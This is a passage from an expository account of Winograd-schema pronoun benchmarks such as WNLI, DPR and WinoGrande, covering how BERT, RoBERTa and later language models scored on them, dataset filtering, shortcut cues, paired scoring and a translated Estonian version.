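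About 65% of the test statements are false, so a program that always answers "false" gets 95 of the 146 right. In May 2019, *Human vs. Muppet* reported that no system on the benchmark's public ranking had beaten that score, although people got about 96%. Some researchers blamed the task, and BERT's developers left out what they called "the problematic WNLI set".

According to *SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduced a successor to the benchmark, many teams submitted the most common answer to every question, so the low scores do not always reflect answers that BERT produced. Some statements also appear in both the training and the development questions with different correct answers, so a model that repeats the answer it memorised in training gets the development question wrong.

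Kocijan and colleagues turned the statements back into pronoun questions. Each statement repeats part of the original sentence with a noun in place of the pronoun. For example, "feared violence" follows "they" in the sentence and "the demonstrators" in the statement, so a program can find both the pronoun and the candidate by matching words. The program then scores "the demonstrators" against the other nouns in the sentence and answers "true" only if "the demonstrators" scores highest.

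Recasting the task was not enough on its own. BERT without fine-tuning got 96 right in this form, one more than always answering "false". With both stages of fine-tuning, it got 109 right (74.7%) and became the first system the team knew of to beat the baseline.

*A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of the format more directly by using one trained model in two ways on WNLI's training and development questions. The model scored 77.1% when choosing the best noun and 74.6% when judging each statement separately against a fixed threshold.

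The 74.7% accuracy is good evidence that the model succeeded on new questions, because the team did not train it on any WNLI data and the test questions came from an unreleased collection. With only 146 questions, though, the true accuracy could be from about 67% to 81%.

The test may also be easier than WSC273. *SuperGLUE*, which reuses the questions, describes them as derived from fiction, and the 2020 review notes that not all of WNLI's examples have a special word. Some therefore resemble PDPs more than schemas. The model that He and colleagues built scored 83.6% on the test questions and 77.1% on the training and development questions, which largely overlap with the published schemas. The test's higher share of false statements could also explain some of that difference.

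Scores then rose quickly. He and colleagues combined BERT's blank-filling score with a second score for how closely the candidate and the pronoun match in context, and fine-tuned both on DPR. A majority vote among model versions from the last six passes through the training data reached 89.0%. *RoBERTa* (2019), on a retrained version of BERT, adopted Kocijan and colleagues' margin loss and also reached 89.0%. T5, a larger Google model that writes out the noun as text, scored 94.5%, close to the human figure.

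Some of these later results are harder to interpret. The 2020 review attributes the improvement mainly to more pretraining and to training on WNLI's own questions. The Oxford team had avoided those questions, partly because they found that the training and test sets overlap when the statements are turned into pronoun questions, though in a later paper they described the test set as separate from every other dataset. He and colleagues trained only on DPR and used WNLI's training and development questions just to choose between versions, so their 89.0% raises less doubt. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) explains that T5's developers trained on none of WNLI's data under that name, but they did train on the successor benchmark's set of schemas, which draws on the same original collection.

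### The 2016 contest questions again

Trinh and Le, He and colleagues, and *WikiCREM* (Kocijan, Camburu and colleagues, 2019) all reported scores on the sixty passages from the contest rather than the full collection of 122 PDPs. Their scores can therefore be compared with those of the hand-built entries.

| System | Correct out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Liu's best contest entry, after correction of the files | 35 (58.3%) |
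| Trinh and Le's five models, no fine-tuning | 42 (70.0%) |
| BERT, no fine-tuning | 43 or 47 (71.7% or 78.3%) |
| BERT fine-tuned by the *WikiCREM* team | 52 (86.7%) |
| He and colleagues' model | 54 (90.0%) |

He and colleagues' score of 54 is exactly what a program needed to enter the second round. Always choosing the first candidate in the passage would score only 32, so that shortcut can't explain the result.

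Two teams used nearly the same method to test BERT without fine-tuning, and the difference between their results shows how much small choices matter on sixty questions. *WikiCREM* tested ten versions of BERT, which scored from 43 to 52, and the table gives the best score. He and colleagues found that removing one part of their training loss raised the score from 54 to 55, and rightly treated the difference as insignificant.

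By this time, some of the questions had appeared in training text. Trinh and Le found some of the 122 PDPs in their web text and removed them. They also trained on books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works, which could include some of the novels that the PDPs came from. A novel does not by itself reveal the answer, since it contains the same ambiguous pronoun as the question. A web page that lists the questions with their answers would be a more serious problem.

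Hand-built systems also did better on these questions once they were public. Liu's team later reached 66.7% with a system that combined a neural network with three knowledge bases. The 2020 review lists a program by Fähndrich and colleagues that scored 74% on PDPs by passing markers through a graph of word meanings. So part of the improvement since 2016 may come from researchers working on questions they could already see.

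But prior exposure does not easily explain why fine-tuning helped. BERT's pretraining text was the same before and after fine-tuning, and its score rose from 43 to 52 in one team's tests and from 47 to 54 in the other's, although He and colleagues had also added their second score. Exposure could explain these increases only if fine-tuning made BERT better at recalling answers it had already seen. No experiment here rules that out, but the improvement on WNLI's unpublished questions makes better recall less likely to be the main cause.

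### What the model does without

BERT processes all the words together and has no separate parsing step, which is where Sharma's program failed on 40 of 240 questions. Any information BERT extracts about who did what stays in the numbers used to compute the final scores.

To test whether a parser would help BERT, Ruan and colleagues restricted some of its layers so that each word drew only on the words the parser had linked it to grammatically. Restricting the last five layers raised the score from 68.1% to 71.1%, but the other three arrangements they tried with the larger BERT lowered it. They had used all of DPR for training and seem to have picked the best arrangement by its score on WSC273 itself. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the lack of a parser was limiting BERT's score.

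A language model can also give similar scores to sentences with words of similar meaning, such as "frail" and "weak", which Sharma's program could not match without a list of synonyms. But a language model never leaves a question unanswered, even when its answer is wrong. Kocijan and colleagues' final model answered all 273 questions, getting 198 right and 75 wrong.

### Why a thousand sentences make a difference

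DPR is far too small to teach a model much about the world. Its sentences mention a few thousand people, animals and objects at most, and the team had removed any sentences that overlapped with the test. The likely explanation is that BERT had already learned useful patterns in pretraining, and fine-tuning taught it to use them to choose between two nouns.

The larger BERT, with about 350 million weights, answered 26 more questions correctly after fine-tuning on DPR, while the smaller one, with 110 million, answered 16 more. In 2018 Opitz and Frank trained a neural network on DPR without a pretrained language model like BERT. The 2020 review reports that it scored 56% on WSC273, while Kocijan and colleagues' 2019 paper reports 63%. Both figures are well below the 71.4% that BERT reached with DPR.

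Ruan and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Their best model scored 52.7% with no fine-tuning and 71.1% after fine-tuning on all 1,882 sentences. With a random fifth of the sentences, about 376, it scored 61.9%, which is half the total gain. A few hundred sentences about other situations can hardly have supplied the facts needed to solve 25 more schemas.

*WikiCREM* provides the clearest test of what fine-tuning adds. It is a second set of 2.4 million Wikipedia questions, this time with only people's names blanked out. Kocijan and colleagues compared it with an equally large set of Wikipedia passages with random words blanked out, using the same loss and distribution of passage lengths for both. BERT scored 59.8% on the DPR test sentences before this training, 59.2% after training on random words and 67.4% after training on names. BERT had already been pretrained on Wikipedia,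 so the gain probably came from practice at deciding which of two people a passage refers to rather than from new facts. On WSC273, however, training on names added only four correct answers.

Part of the gain may come simply from learning the format. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored 61.9% by filling in a blank, but only 52.0% with Ruan and colleagues' method, which splits the sentence at the connecting word and has BERT judge whether the second half follows the first. Both "the man was so weak" and "the son was so weak" are reasonable continuations, so BERT's original training in recognizing passages that belong together helped little. Fine-tuning brought the two methods within about three points of each other.

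Training on complete pairs of sentences may also help, because a model cannot get both sentences right by always preferring the same noun. Kocijan and colleagues took the model already trained on MaskedWiki and fine-tuned it on half of DPR in two ways. It scored 66.3% when that half contained one sentence from each pair and 70.3% when it contained complete pairs. But the difference is eleven questions in a single comparison, which is too little evidence to be sure.

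These experiments don't show what BERT learned in pretraining. It may have learned something close to a fact, such as that weak people struggle to lift things. Or it may have learned a looser pattern, such as that when someone "couldn't" do something "because he was" lacking in some ability, "he" is usually the one who tried. Such a pattern would resemble one of Dhondt's axioms, but BERT would have learned it from text and stored it in a form no one can read. Either explanation is consistent with BERT choosing the right answer for the man and his son. In either case DPR would also help, since the students' sentences often have the same form as the schemas.

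One result fits neither explanation well. Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on nine-tenths of WSC273 at a time, about 246 sentences, and tested it on the remaining tenth. They saw no improvement, although a similar number of the students' easier sentences should have helped considerably. The expert schemas may be too varied for BERT to learn from so few. With DPR, by contrast, the score rose from 68.5% with four-fifths of the sentences to 71.1% with all of them, and Ruan and colleagues suggested that researchers write more sentences.

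## RoBERTa fine-tuned on forty thousand crowd-written questions

A few months after Ruan and colleagues suggested that researchers write more sentences, Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI introduced WinoGrande, a set more than twenty times the size of DPR. They paid crowd workers to write it. After fine-tuning on WinoGrande, RoBERTa, the retrained version of BERT, scored 90.1% on WSC273 but only 79.1% on WinoGrande's own test.

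The team wanted a harder test as much as training material. Models already scored about 90% on one version of the expert-written schemas, and the team suspected that the models were relying on patterns in how people write such questions.

### Writing and checking the questions

The workers were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and earned $0.40 for each pair of twins. Because people tend to repeat themselves when they invent pairs from nothing, each worker had to use a word from a randomly assigned article on WikiHow, a site of how-to guides. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of its words with its twin. Some pairs involved two people of the same gender and others two objects, as in a question about a door that opened louder than a window "because the ___ had less grease on its hinges".

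The workers wrote about 77,000 questions. At the rate Davis wrote the original schemas, one person would have needed about 13,000 hours to write that many pairs.

Three other workers then checked each question. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words around the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 questions (68%) passed.

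### How the AfLite filter works

A person checking one question at a time cannot notice a pattern that runs through thousands of them. The team wrote a program called AfLite to find such patterns and remove the questions that contain them.

The researchers first fine-tuned a copy of RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discarded those questions. The copy converted each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question.

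AfLite then trains a linear classifier on 10,000 randomly chosen embeddings. This simple program multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the first or second option depending on the total. The classifier then predicts the answers to the remaining 37,000 questions. AfLite does this 64 times with different random selections, so in the first round each question gets about fifty predictions from classifiers that did not train on it.

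A question's score is the share of those predictions that are right, so forty right out of fifty gives 0.8. AfLite removes the 500 highest-scoring questions, provided they score at least 0.75, and starts again with new classifiers on the rest. It stops when a round has fewer than 500 questions to remove. This left 12,282 questions, which implies about seventy rounds.

In one pair that AfLite removed, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak or, in the twin sentence, very strong. The negative word goes with the worse climber and the positive word with the better one. Dhondt's good-and-bad axiom relied on the same kind of pattern. In a pair that AfLite kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. Neither waking time is good or bad in itself, so the pattern doesn't help identify "he".

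Sakaguchi and colleagues regard the pattern in the climbing pair as a spurious bias, but it is also common sense that weak climbers stick to easy walls. AfLite removes a question if a simple classifier can predict the answer from RoBERTa's embedding, which could reflect either a shortcut or a correct interpretation of the sentence. The remaining questions are therefore hard for RoBERTa partly because of this filtering.

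The team split the remaining questions into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for testing. They then put about 31,000 of the removed questions back into the training set, bringing it to 40,938 questions.

### What the extra questions bought

Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on training sets of different sizes and gave each version the WinoGrande test.

| Training questions | Accuracy on the WinoGrande test |
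|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% |
| 640 | 58.6% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% |

When trained on 160 questions, RoBERTa did no better than guessing. The first three fourfold increases in training questions each added between seven and nine points, but the last added only 4.4. The team estimated that RoBERTa would need more than 118,000 questions to match the human score of 94%. That figure seems far too low, because if every further fourfold increase added 4.4 points, RoBERTa would need about 4.5 million.

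Fine-tuning RoBERTa on all of DPR gave 58.9% accuracy, about the same as fine-tuning it on 640 WinoGrande questions. Two older methods scored close to chance, with Emami and colleagues' web searches at 49.6% and Trinh and Le's language models at 50.9%.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tested RoBERTa without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word and had the model choose between the two special words. Among the questions that suited this method, RoBERTa got 54.9% right on WinoGrande and 73.9% on the expert schemas, so the expert schemas were easier for it even before it was trained on practice questions.

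The extra training questions helped much less on the older tests than on WinoGrande itself. The counts here follow from the published percentages:

| Test | RoBERTa fine-tuned on DPR | RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | 227 of 273 (83.1%) | 246 of 273 (90.1%) |
| PDPs | 69 of 80 (86.3%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |
| SuperGLUE's version of WNLI | 122 of 146 (83.6%) | 125 of 146 (85.6%) |
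| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 79.1% |

RoBERTa answered 19 more WSC273 questions correctly when fine-tuned on WinoGrande than when fine-tuned on DPR, which is unlikely to be luck. It answered only one more correctly on the PDPs and three more on the WNLI questions. The WNLI scores also came after further training on SuperGLUE's own questions, and RoBERTa's developers had already reached 89.0% on that test without WinoGrande.

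Replacing BERT with RoBERTa seems to have helped more than replacing DPR with WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Wikipedia questions and DPR, and it got 198 of the WSC273 questions right. RoBERTa got 227 right after fine-tuning on DPR alone, although the two teams trained their models in slightly different ways.

### Why rough questions prepared a model for polished ones

WinoGrande's questions are less carefully written than the expert schemas, and some are plainly wrong. In one training question, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is often sloppy because ___ was careless, and the answer key lists Amy instead of Cynthia. Yet a model trained on such questions did nearly as well on the schemas as individual people, who average 92.1%.

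Part of the explanation is that the expert schemas contain more shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues took RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande and showed it only the part of each sentence that contains the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". With so little information it should have scored about 50%. It scored 53.1% on WinoGrande but 64.9% on the expert schemas.

Such shortcuts cannot account for the whole score, since the model still needed the rest of the sentence to get from 65% to 90%. When Elazar and colleagues left out the 37 schemas that earlier researchers had marked as associative, the score fell only from 89.7% to 89.5%.

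RoBERTa also needed less training for the expert schemas than for WinoGrande's own questions. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on a random third of WinoGrande's training questions. It scored 73.3% on WinoGrande's validation questions, compared with 79.7% when trained on the full set. On a version of the expert schemas, it scored 85.6% with a third of the questions and 86.0% with all of them. The other two-thirds of the training questions therefore mainly improved RoBERTa's accuracy on WinoGrande.

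Wrong answers in the training set seem to have done little harm. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a detector for mislabelled questions, and it flagged only 31 of the forty thousand. But two of the researchers checked by hand a sample of about fifty questions that the detector had passed, and found that about 13% were mislabelled or ambiguous. That rate would mean several thousand in the full set, though the sample was small. RoBERTa learned well anyway, probably because random errors favour no particular rule and so largely cancel out.

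The easy questions were useful too, apparently because RoBERTa needs some of them before it can learn anything from hard ones. When Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on only the 9,248 training questions that had survived AfLite, it scored no better than chance. Swayamdipta and colleagues found something similar when they ranked questions by how much RoBERTa had wavered on them during training. Training on the top third worked better than training on the full set, and RoBERTa scored 87.6% on the expert schemas. But training on only the top 17% failed completely until the researchers replaced a tenth of those questions with easy ones.

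Elazar and colleagues suggest another reason, that the training questions may supply the facts. In one expert schema, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. A WinoGrande training question compares a steel property with a wooden one and asks which was harder. A model that learns from this question that steel is hard has an advantage on the schema, but learns nothing about styrofoam, the material in the schema's twin. Elazar and colleagues argue that nobody could teach common sense this way because there are too many facts. They conclude that the models had acquired little common sense in pretraining, and that researchers should use WinoGrande for testing, not training.

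Their evidence comes from BERT, RoBERTa and a related model called ALBERT, but results from a larger model, GPT-3, suggest the opposite. Kocijan and colleagues list scores of 88.3% on WSC273 and 77.7% on WinoGrande for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 saw at most a few dozen examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Elazar and colleagues note that its pretraining text included some of the expert schemas, so the WSC273 score may be inflated. This overlap does not explain the WinoGrande score, which is only slightly below RoBERTa's after training on forty thousand questions. A few dozen examples can show a model the format but can hardly teach it the facts, so most of the knowledge GPT-3 used must have come from pretraining.

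### Flaws in the test itself

Kocijan and colleagues object that many questions in the filtered set are not Winograd schemas. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them "had terrible nerves recently". Associating anxiety with nerves is enough to choose Robert. In another, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths "because the ___ were square", so the answer is already in the sentence. Kocijan and colleagues do not say how many questions have such faults.

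Sakaguchi and colleagues had tested for word association. They trained RoBERTa on only the words around the blank, and it scored 50.0%. But this test could not detect the problem with Justin and Robert, because "anxiety" comes in the previous sentence, which was not in the model's input.

AfLite also broke up many pairs by removing one twin and keeping the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the filtered questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The higher figure seems right, since Elazar and colleagues found twins for only 568 of the 1,267 validation questions, leaving 55% without one.

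The missing twins raise the scores. Elazar and colleagues' RoBERTa got 78.3% of all the validation questions right but only 71.5% of those with a twin, so it must have got about 84% of the others right. A shortcut that gives both twins the same answer scores 50% on them, but it can score higher on questions without a twin.

### Scores since 2019

Fine-tuned language models soon scored well on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues list scores of 84.6% and 89.4% in 2020 for two versions of Google's T5, both fine-tuned on WinoGrande. In 2021, UNICORN, which is T5 fine-tuned on WinoGrande and several other commonsense tasks, reached 91.3%. Kocijan and colleagues comment that this happened "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", the outcome WinoGrande's designers had hoped to prevent.

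Later models approached and then passed that score without being fine-tuned specifically for the test. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports 87.5% for GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. In November 2025, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues tested twelve models on the 1,767 test questions, with three examples in each prompt (*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%, slightly higher than the majority answer of three people scored.

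There is little room to improve on that score. While translating the questions, Ojastu and colleagues found that 89 of them, or 5%, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Four open models averaged 56.5% on those questions, close to guessing. A model that guessed on all 89 and answered every other question correctly would score about 97.5%.

*Think Twice* (2026) reports that a range of small open models with only general training still score only 61% to 71% on the test. RoBERTa is much smaller than any of them, but it did better in 2019 because it had been trained on the task. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev scored 91.4% on the validation questions.

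### The same questions in Estonian

A model might do well on WinoGrande because it has learned common patterns in English sentences of this type. One way to check is to translate the questions, and Ojastu and colleagues used Estonian, which has far less text available for pretraining than English.

Literal translation can give away the answer to a question. One question says that a girl ate less beans than meat because the ___ made her full. In Estonian the verb agrees in number with its subject, so a singular verb rules out "beans". The translators reworded the sentence to avoid this. They also corrected the 89 faulty questions and replaced references that Estonian readers might not know. For example, a question about cacti in desert gardens became one about junipers on islands.

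| Model | English | Estonian, translated by people | Estonian, translated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 93.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6% | 91.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 82.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 84.3% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion weights | 83.4% | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 55.5% | 54.2% | 53.8% |

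The researchers turned off GPT-5's step-by-step reasoning and kept Gemini 2.5 Pro's to a minimum, so both models might have scored higher under normal conditions.

The five commercial models averaged 88.2% in English and 87.8% in the human Estonian translation. The corrections inflate the Estonian scores a little, but the real drop is probably only a point or two, so these models' ability to answer the questions does not depend much on English wording. The larger open models lost 5.5 points on average and Qwen lost twelve, although a model with poor Estonian could fail a question that it would answer correctly in English.

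Machine translation lowered nearly every score further. A translator who checked GPT-4o's version found that it had changed the meaning of 15% of the questions that the human translators had neither adapted nor corrected. Giving the newer GPT-4.1 a longer prompt with detailed instructions reduced this to 12% but hardly changed the models' scores. Several other versions of WinoGrande, including the Italian, Romanian and Lithuanian ones, are unedited machine translations, so low scores on them may be due to translation errors.

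## Scoring twins together and rewording the sentences

Fine-tuned RoBERTa's score of about 90% on the expert-written schemas may reflect common sense, but the model may also have favoured nouns that often appear near the special word, or seen the answers in its training text. Researchers checked for these possibilities by altering the sentences and changing how they counted correct answers. Scores fell sharply for early language models without fine-tuning, but less for fine-tuned RoBERTa.

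### Word associations and swapped candidates

In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) first looked for schemas that break the rule against word associations. Three annotators saw only the two candidates and the part of each sentence that contains the pronoun. All three found a giveaway association, like the one between "roof" and "repaired", in 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%).

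The researchers then swapped the candidates in the 131 sentences that still made sense afterwards, which should reverse the answer. They could not use a sentence about a man with broken ankles who is walking with crutches, because the swapped version would say he is walking with ankles.

| System | 37 associative sentences | Other 236 sentences | 131 sentences before the swap | After the swap | Right both times |
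|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's fourteen models | 83.8% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 53.4% | 31% |
| GPT-2 (774 million weights) | 91.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 61.8% | 47% |
| Emami and colleagues' web searches | 50.0% | 58.3% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 54% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and how often each system changed its answer. Trinh and Le's models should have changed their answer every time the names were swapped, but they did so for only 58 of the 131 sentences, fewer than expected from random guessing. For the other 73, they chose the same name in both versions.

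The swap had no effect on Emami and colleagues' rule-based system, which never searches for the candidates themselves. Both before and after the swap, the system found evidence for about 105 of the 131 sentences and got about 64 right. The table counts the unanswered sentences as guesses. On all of WSC273, the system scored twelve points below GPT-2, but it did at least as well when both versions had to be right. Its lead in the last column is small enough to be due to chance.

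Trichelair and colleagues also warned that WSC273 is small. If ten programs guess at random, the chance that the best of them scores above 55% is more than one in three. Kocijan and colleagues replied that even 100 questions are plenty to distinguish a program that scores 50% from one that scores 95%. So the set's small size is a reason to doubt scores like 57%, but not scores like 90%.

### Seven ways to reword a schema

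Trichelair and colleagues did not test any fine-tuned models on the schemas. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, did. They started from 285 schema sentences and wrote 1,760 altered versions, none of which should change who or what the pronoun refers to. For "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," the changes were:

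- tense: "Sid is explaining his theory"
- number: "Sid and Johnny explained their theory to Mark and Andrew"
- gender: Lucy and Emma in place of Sid and Mark
- voice: "The theory was explained by Sid to Mark"
- relative clause: a description of Sid inserted after the name
- adverb: "Sid diligently explained"
- synonyms or names: John and Jad in place of Sid and Mark

The researchers measured accuracy and stability, the share of altered sentences that got the same answer as the original. This table lists accuracy first and stability second. The figures for people are based on the majority answers of three crowd workers.

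| Change | People | RoBERTa, no fine-tuning | RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 69.8% | 88.4% |
| Tense | 96.8%, 96.7% | 69.4%, 91.5% | 89.3%, 96.1% |
| Number | 94.5%, 94.9% | 64.4%, 77.5% | 88.5%, 94.1% |
| Gender | 92.3%, 92.9% | 53.6%, 61.3% | 86.5%, 97.4% |
| Voice | 92.3%, 91.2% | 66.8%, 79.1% | 83.6%, 91.4% |
| Relative clause | 91.2%, 91.1% | 68.6%, 83.8% | 86.9%, 92.2% |
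| Adverb | 95.4%, 96.1% | 69.6%, 89.8% | 88.7%, 94.7% |
| Synonyms or names | 96.1%, 96.1% | 57.5%, 68.8% | 89.1%, 96.1% |

Not every change could be made to every sentence, so the rows do not all cover the same set. Abdou and colleagues compared each altered sentence with its original and found that accuracy fell by an average of 5.2 points for RoBERTa without fine-tuning, 3.8 for people and 1.1 for fine-tuned RoBERTa.

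Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worst when the names changed, although it doesn't matter to the story whether Sid or Lucy explains a theory. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande almost removed this weakness. The model was then about as stable as people, at 95.2% on average compared with 94.3%, though it still made more mistakes than they did. The BERT model that Kocijan and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia questions and DPR was less stable, at 85.1%.

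Fine-tuned RoBERTa was weakest on passive sentences and relative clauses. Abdou and colleagues parsed WinoGrande and found that only about 5% of its questions are passive and about 6.5% contain a relative clause, so the model had little training on either. But people also did worst on these two changes, and some of the altered sentences are awkward. The published example of a relative clause begins "Sid, which we had seen on the discussion panel with Chris", which is ungrammatical and adds a third person. Three linguistics students later went through 99 sentences that the crowd workers had got wrong. They judged ten too ambiguous to answer and got 22 of the others wrong.

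A model can be stable without being accurate. A simple program that counted which words occur together kept all its answers under six of the seven changes to the sentences, but it was only 54% accurate. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many answers change. BERT without fine-tuning lost only 1.3 points of accuracy on average, yet it changed about 19% of its answers. Each question has two candidates, so a changed answer must go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. About 10% of BERT's answers must therefore have become wrong and about 9% right.

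Abdou and colleagues also found that more than half of the sentences BERT got right by the widest margins were among those it got most badly wrong when the special word changed. In one schema, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly, since "she" always has good luck. In the twin, "she" always wears a red turban. BERT strongly preferred Alice both times, so the first sentence was one of its most confident successes and the second was one of its most confident mistakes.

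### Giving credit only for complete pairs

The usual scoring gives BERT half credit for the Alice and Jade twins, although changing the words that determine the correct answer did not change BERT's choice. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave a point only if a model answered both twins correctly.

Scoring twins together lowers the score expected from guessing from 50% to 25%, because a guesser has a one-in-two chance on each twin and must get both right. A program that always chooses the same noun for both twins scores 50% on single sentences but zero on pairs.

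Suppose a program answers four schemas, or eight sentences, and gets six sentences right. It scores 75% when each sentence counts separately. When twins are scored together, a pair counts only if both answers are right. The program then still scores 75% if both mistakes are in the same schema, but only 50% if they are in different schemas, because two of the four pairs now contain a mistake.

Elazar and colleagues applied this paired scoring to RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande, using 136 expert-written pairs and the 284 complete pairs among WinoGrande's validation questions. They also applied it to two tests with shortened sentences. One kept only the part of the sentence that contains the pronoun, and the other removed only the candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In both tests, the model still chose between the two nouns.

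| What RoBERTa saw | Schemas, single sentences | Schemas, pairs | WinoGrande, single sentences | WinoGrande, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| No candidates in the sentence | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The drop from 89.7% to 79.4% looks worse than it is, because any program that makes mistakes usually loses points when twins are scored together. A fairer comparison is how far each score gets from the level of guessing toward a perfect score. By that measure, RoBERTa falls from 79% to 73% on the schemas and rises slightly on WinoGrande, from 43% to 45%. The result of twin scoring alone is therefore weak evidence against the fine-tuned model.

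Scoring twins together shows that whenever RoBERTa failed on a schema, it chose the same noun for both twins. It got 28 of the 272 schema sentences wrong, and each mistake was in a different one of the 136 pairs, so it got the other twin in each of those pairs right.

On WinoGrande, by contrast, it got both twins wrong in about 44 of the 284 pairs. This may be partly because AfLite kept questions for which RoBERTa's embeddings pointed to the wrong answer.

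The scores on incomplete sentences are stronger evidence of hints in the schemas. Without the candidates, RoBERTa got both twins right in 40% of the schema pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the trophy pair right this way, and also when given only "because it is too large" and "because it is too small". Elazar and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa memorised this much-quoted example. They found the sentence on three websites, two of which are in the index of a web crawl that RoBERTa's developers used.

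Without the sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had marked as associative, the score for the part with the pronoun fell to exactly 25%, while the score for sentences without candidates fell only to 34%. The annotators had therefore found many of the hints, but not all. Even so, RoBERTa solved twice as many pairs when given the whole sentence as it did without the candidates.

### How much did fine-tuning supply?

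Elazar and colleagues also used twin scoring when they tested models without fine-tuning. In this test, a model had to fill in the hidden special word. To get the trophy pair right, it had to choose "large" for the trophy and "small" for the suitcase.

On WinoGrande, none of the six models reached the 25% expected from guessing. RoBERTa answered both questions correctly in 12.5% of the pairs, and the best model, the largest version of ALBERT, did so in 20.8%. On the expert schemas, RoBERTa scored 47.8% and ALBERT 57.6%. Elazar and colleagues trusted the WinoGrande results more because WinoGrande contains fewer hints, and they concluded that the models were answering at random.

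The answers do not look random, however. The published percentages fit a set of 144 WinoGrande pairs, of which RoBERTa got 18 completely right and 4 exactly backwards. In the other 122 it chose the same special word for both nouns, perhaps because that word is more common. Guessing would give about 36 right, 36 backwards and 72 with the same word. When the noun did change RoBERTa's choice, it usually got both answers right. ALBERT's figures are similar, with 30 pairs right and 5 backwards. Both models seem to have had some relevant knowledge, but it seldom outweighed their preference for one word.

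Elazar and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 16,000 WinoGrande questions. This time the models chose between the two nouns, as in the normal task.

| Training questions | RoBERTa, complete pairs | ALBERT, complete pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6% | 17.2% |
| 500 | 14.2% | 32.4% |
| 2,000 | 16.4% | 53.3% |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | 64.2% |

RoBERTa's slow improvement fits Elazar and colleagues' view that the practice questions supplied much of the common sense, but ALBERT's results do not fit it well. The first 2,000 sentences tripled ALBERT's score, though they contain few facts about the world, and the next 14,000 added only eleven points. Elazar and colleagues accept that ALBERT may already have had some of the knowledge and needed practice only in reasoning with it.

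Kocijan and colleagues broadly agree that a fine-tuned model's success at pronouns is poor evidence of general common sense. A model may correctly resolve a pronoun that depends on small things fitting into large ones, but be unable to use that fact for anything else. But they add that Elazar and colleagues' analysis does not cover the later successes of models without supervised training.

The main example at the time was GPT-3. Elazar and colleagues called its results "rather impressive", but were concerned that its training text had included some of the schemas. Its developers had already checked for this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They flagged 45% of the schemas as overlapping with the training text, but accuracy on the rest was only 2.6% lower.

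Scoring twins together would not lower the best prompted models' scores much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 94.7% of WinoGrande's test questions correctly. Even if every mistake fell in a different pair, it would get both questions right in 89.4% of the pairs. This assumes that the model does equally well on questions with and without a twin, which was not true of RoBERTa.

### Paraphrases and leaked answers

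Researchers at the University of Antwerp tested a more thorough rewording in *WinoWhat*. They rewrote WinoGrande's validation questions so that the blank comes at the end. The trophy sentence, for example, could become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___." Five language models proposed new versions, and the researchers chose the best and corrected 433 of them by hand. They also removed 82 faulty questions.

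All ten open models tested, from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families, did worse on the paraphrases, by 6 to 12 points. None was fine-tuned on pronoun questions. The score of the best model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, fell from 78% to 70%.

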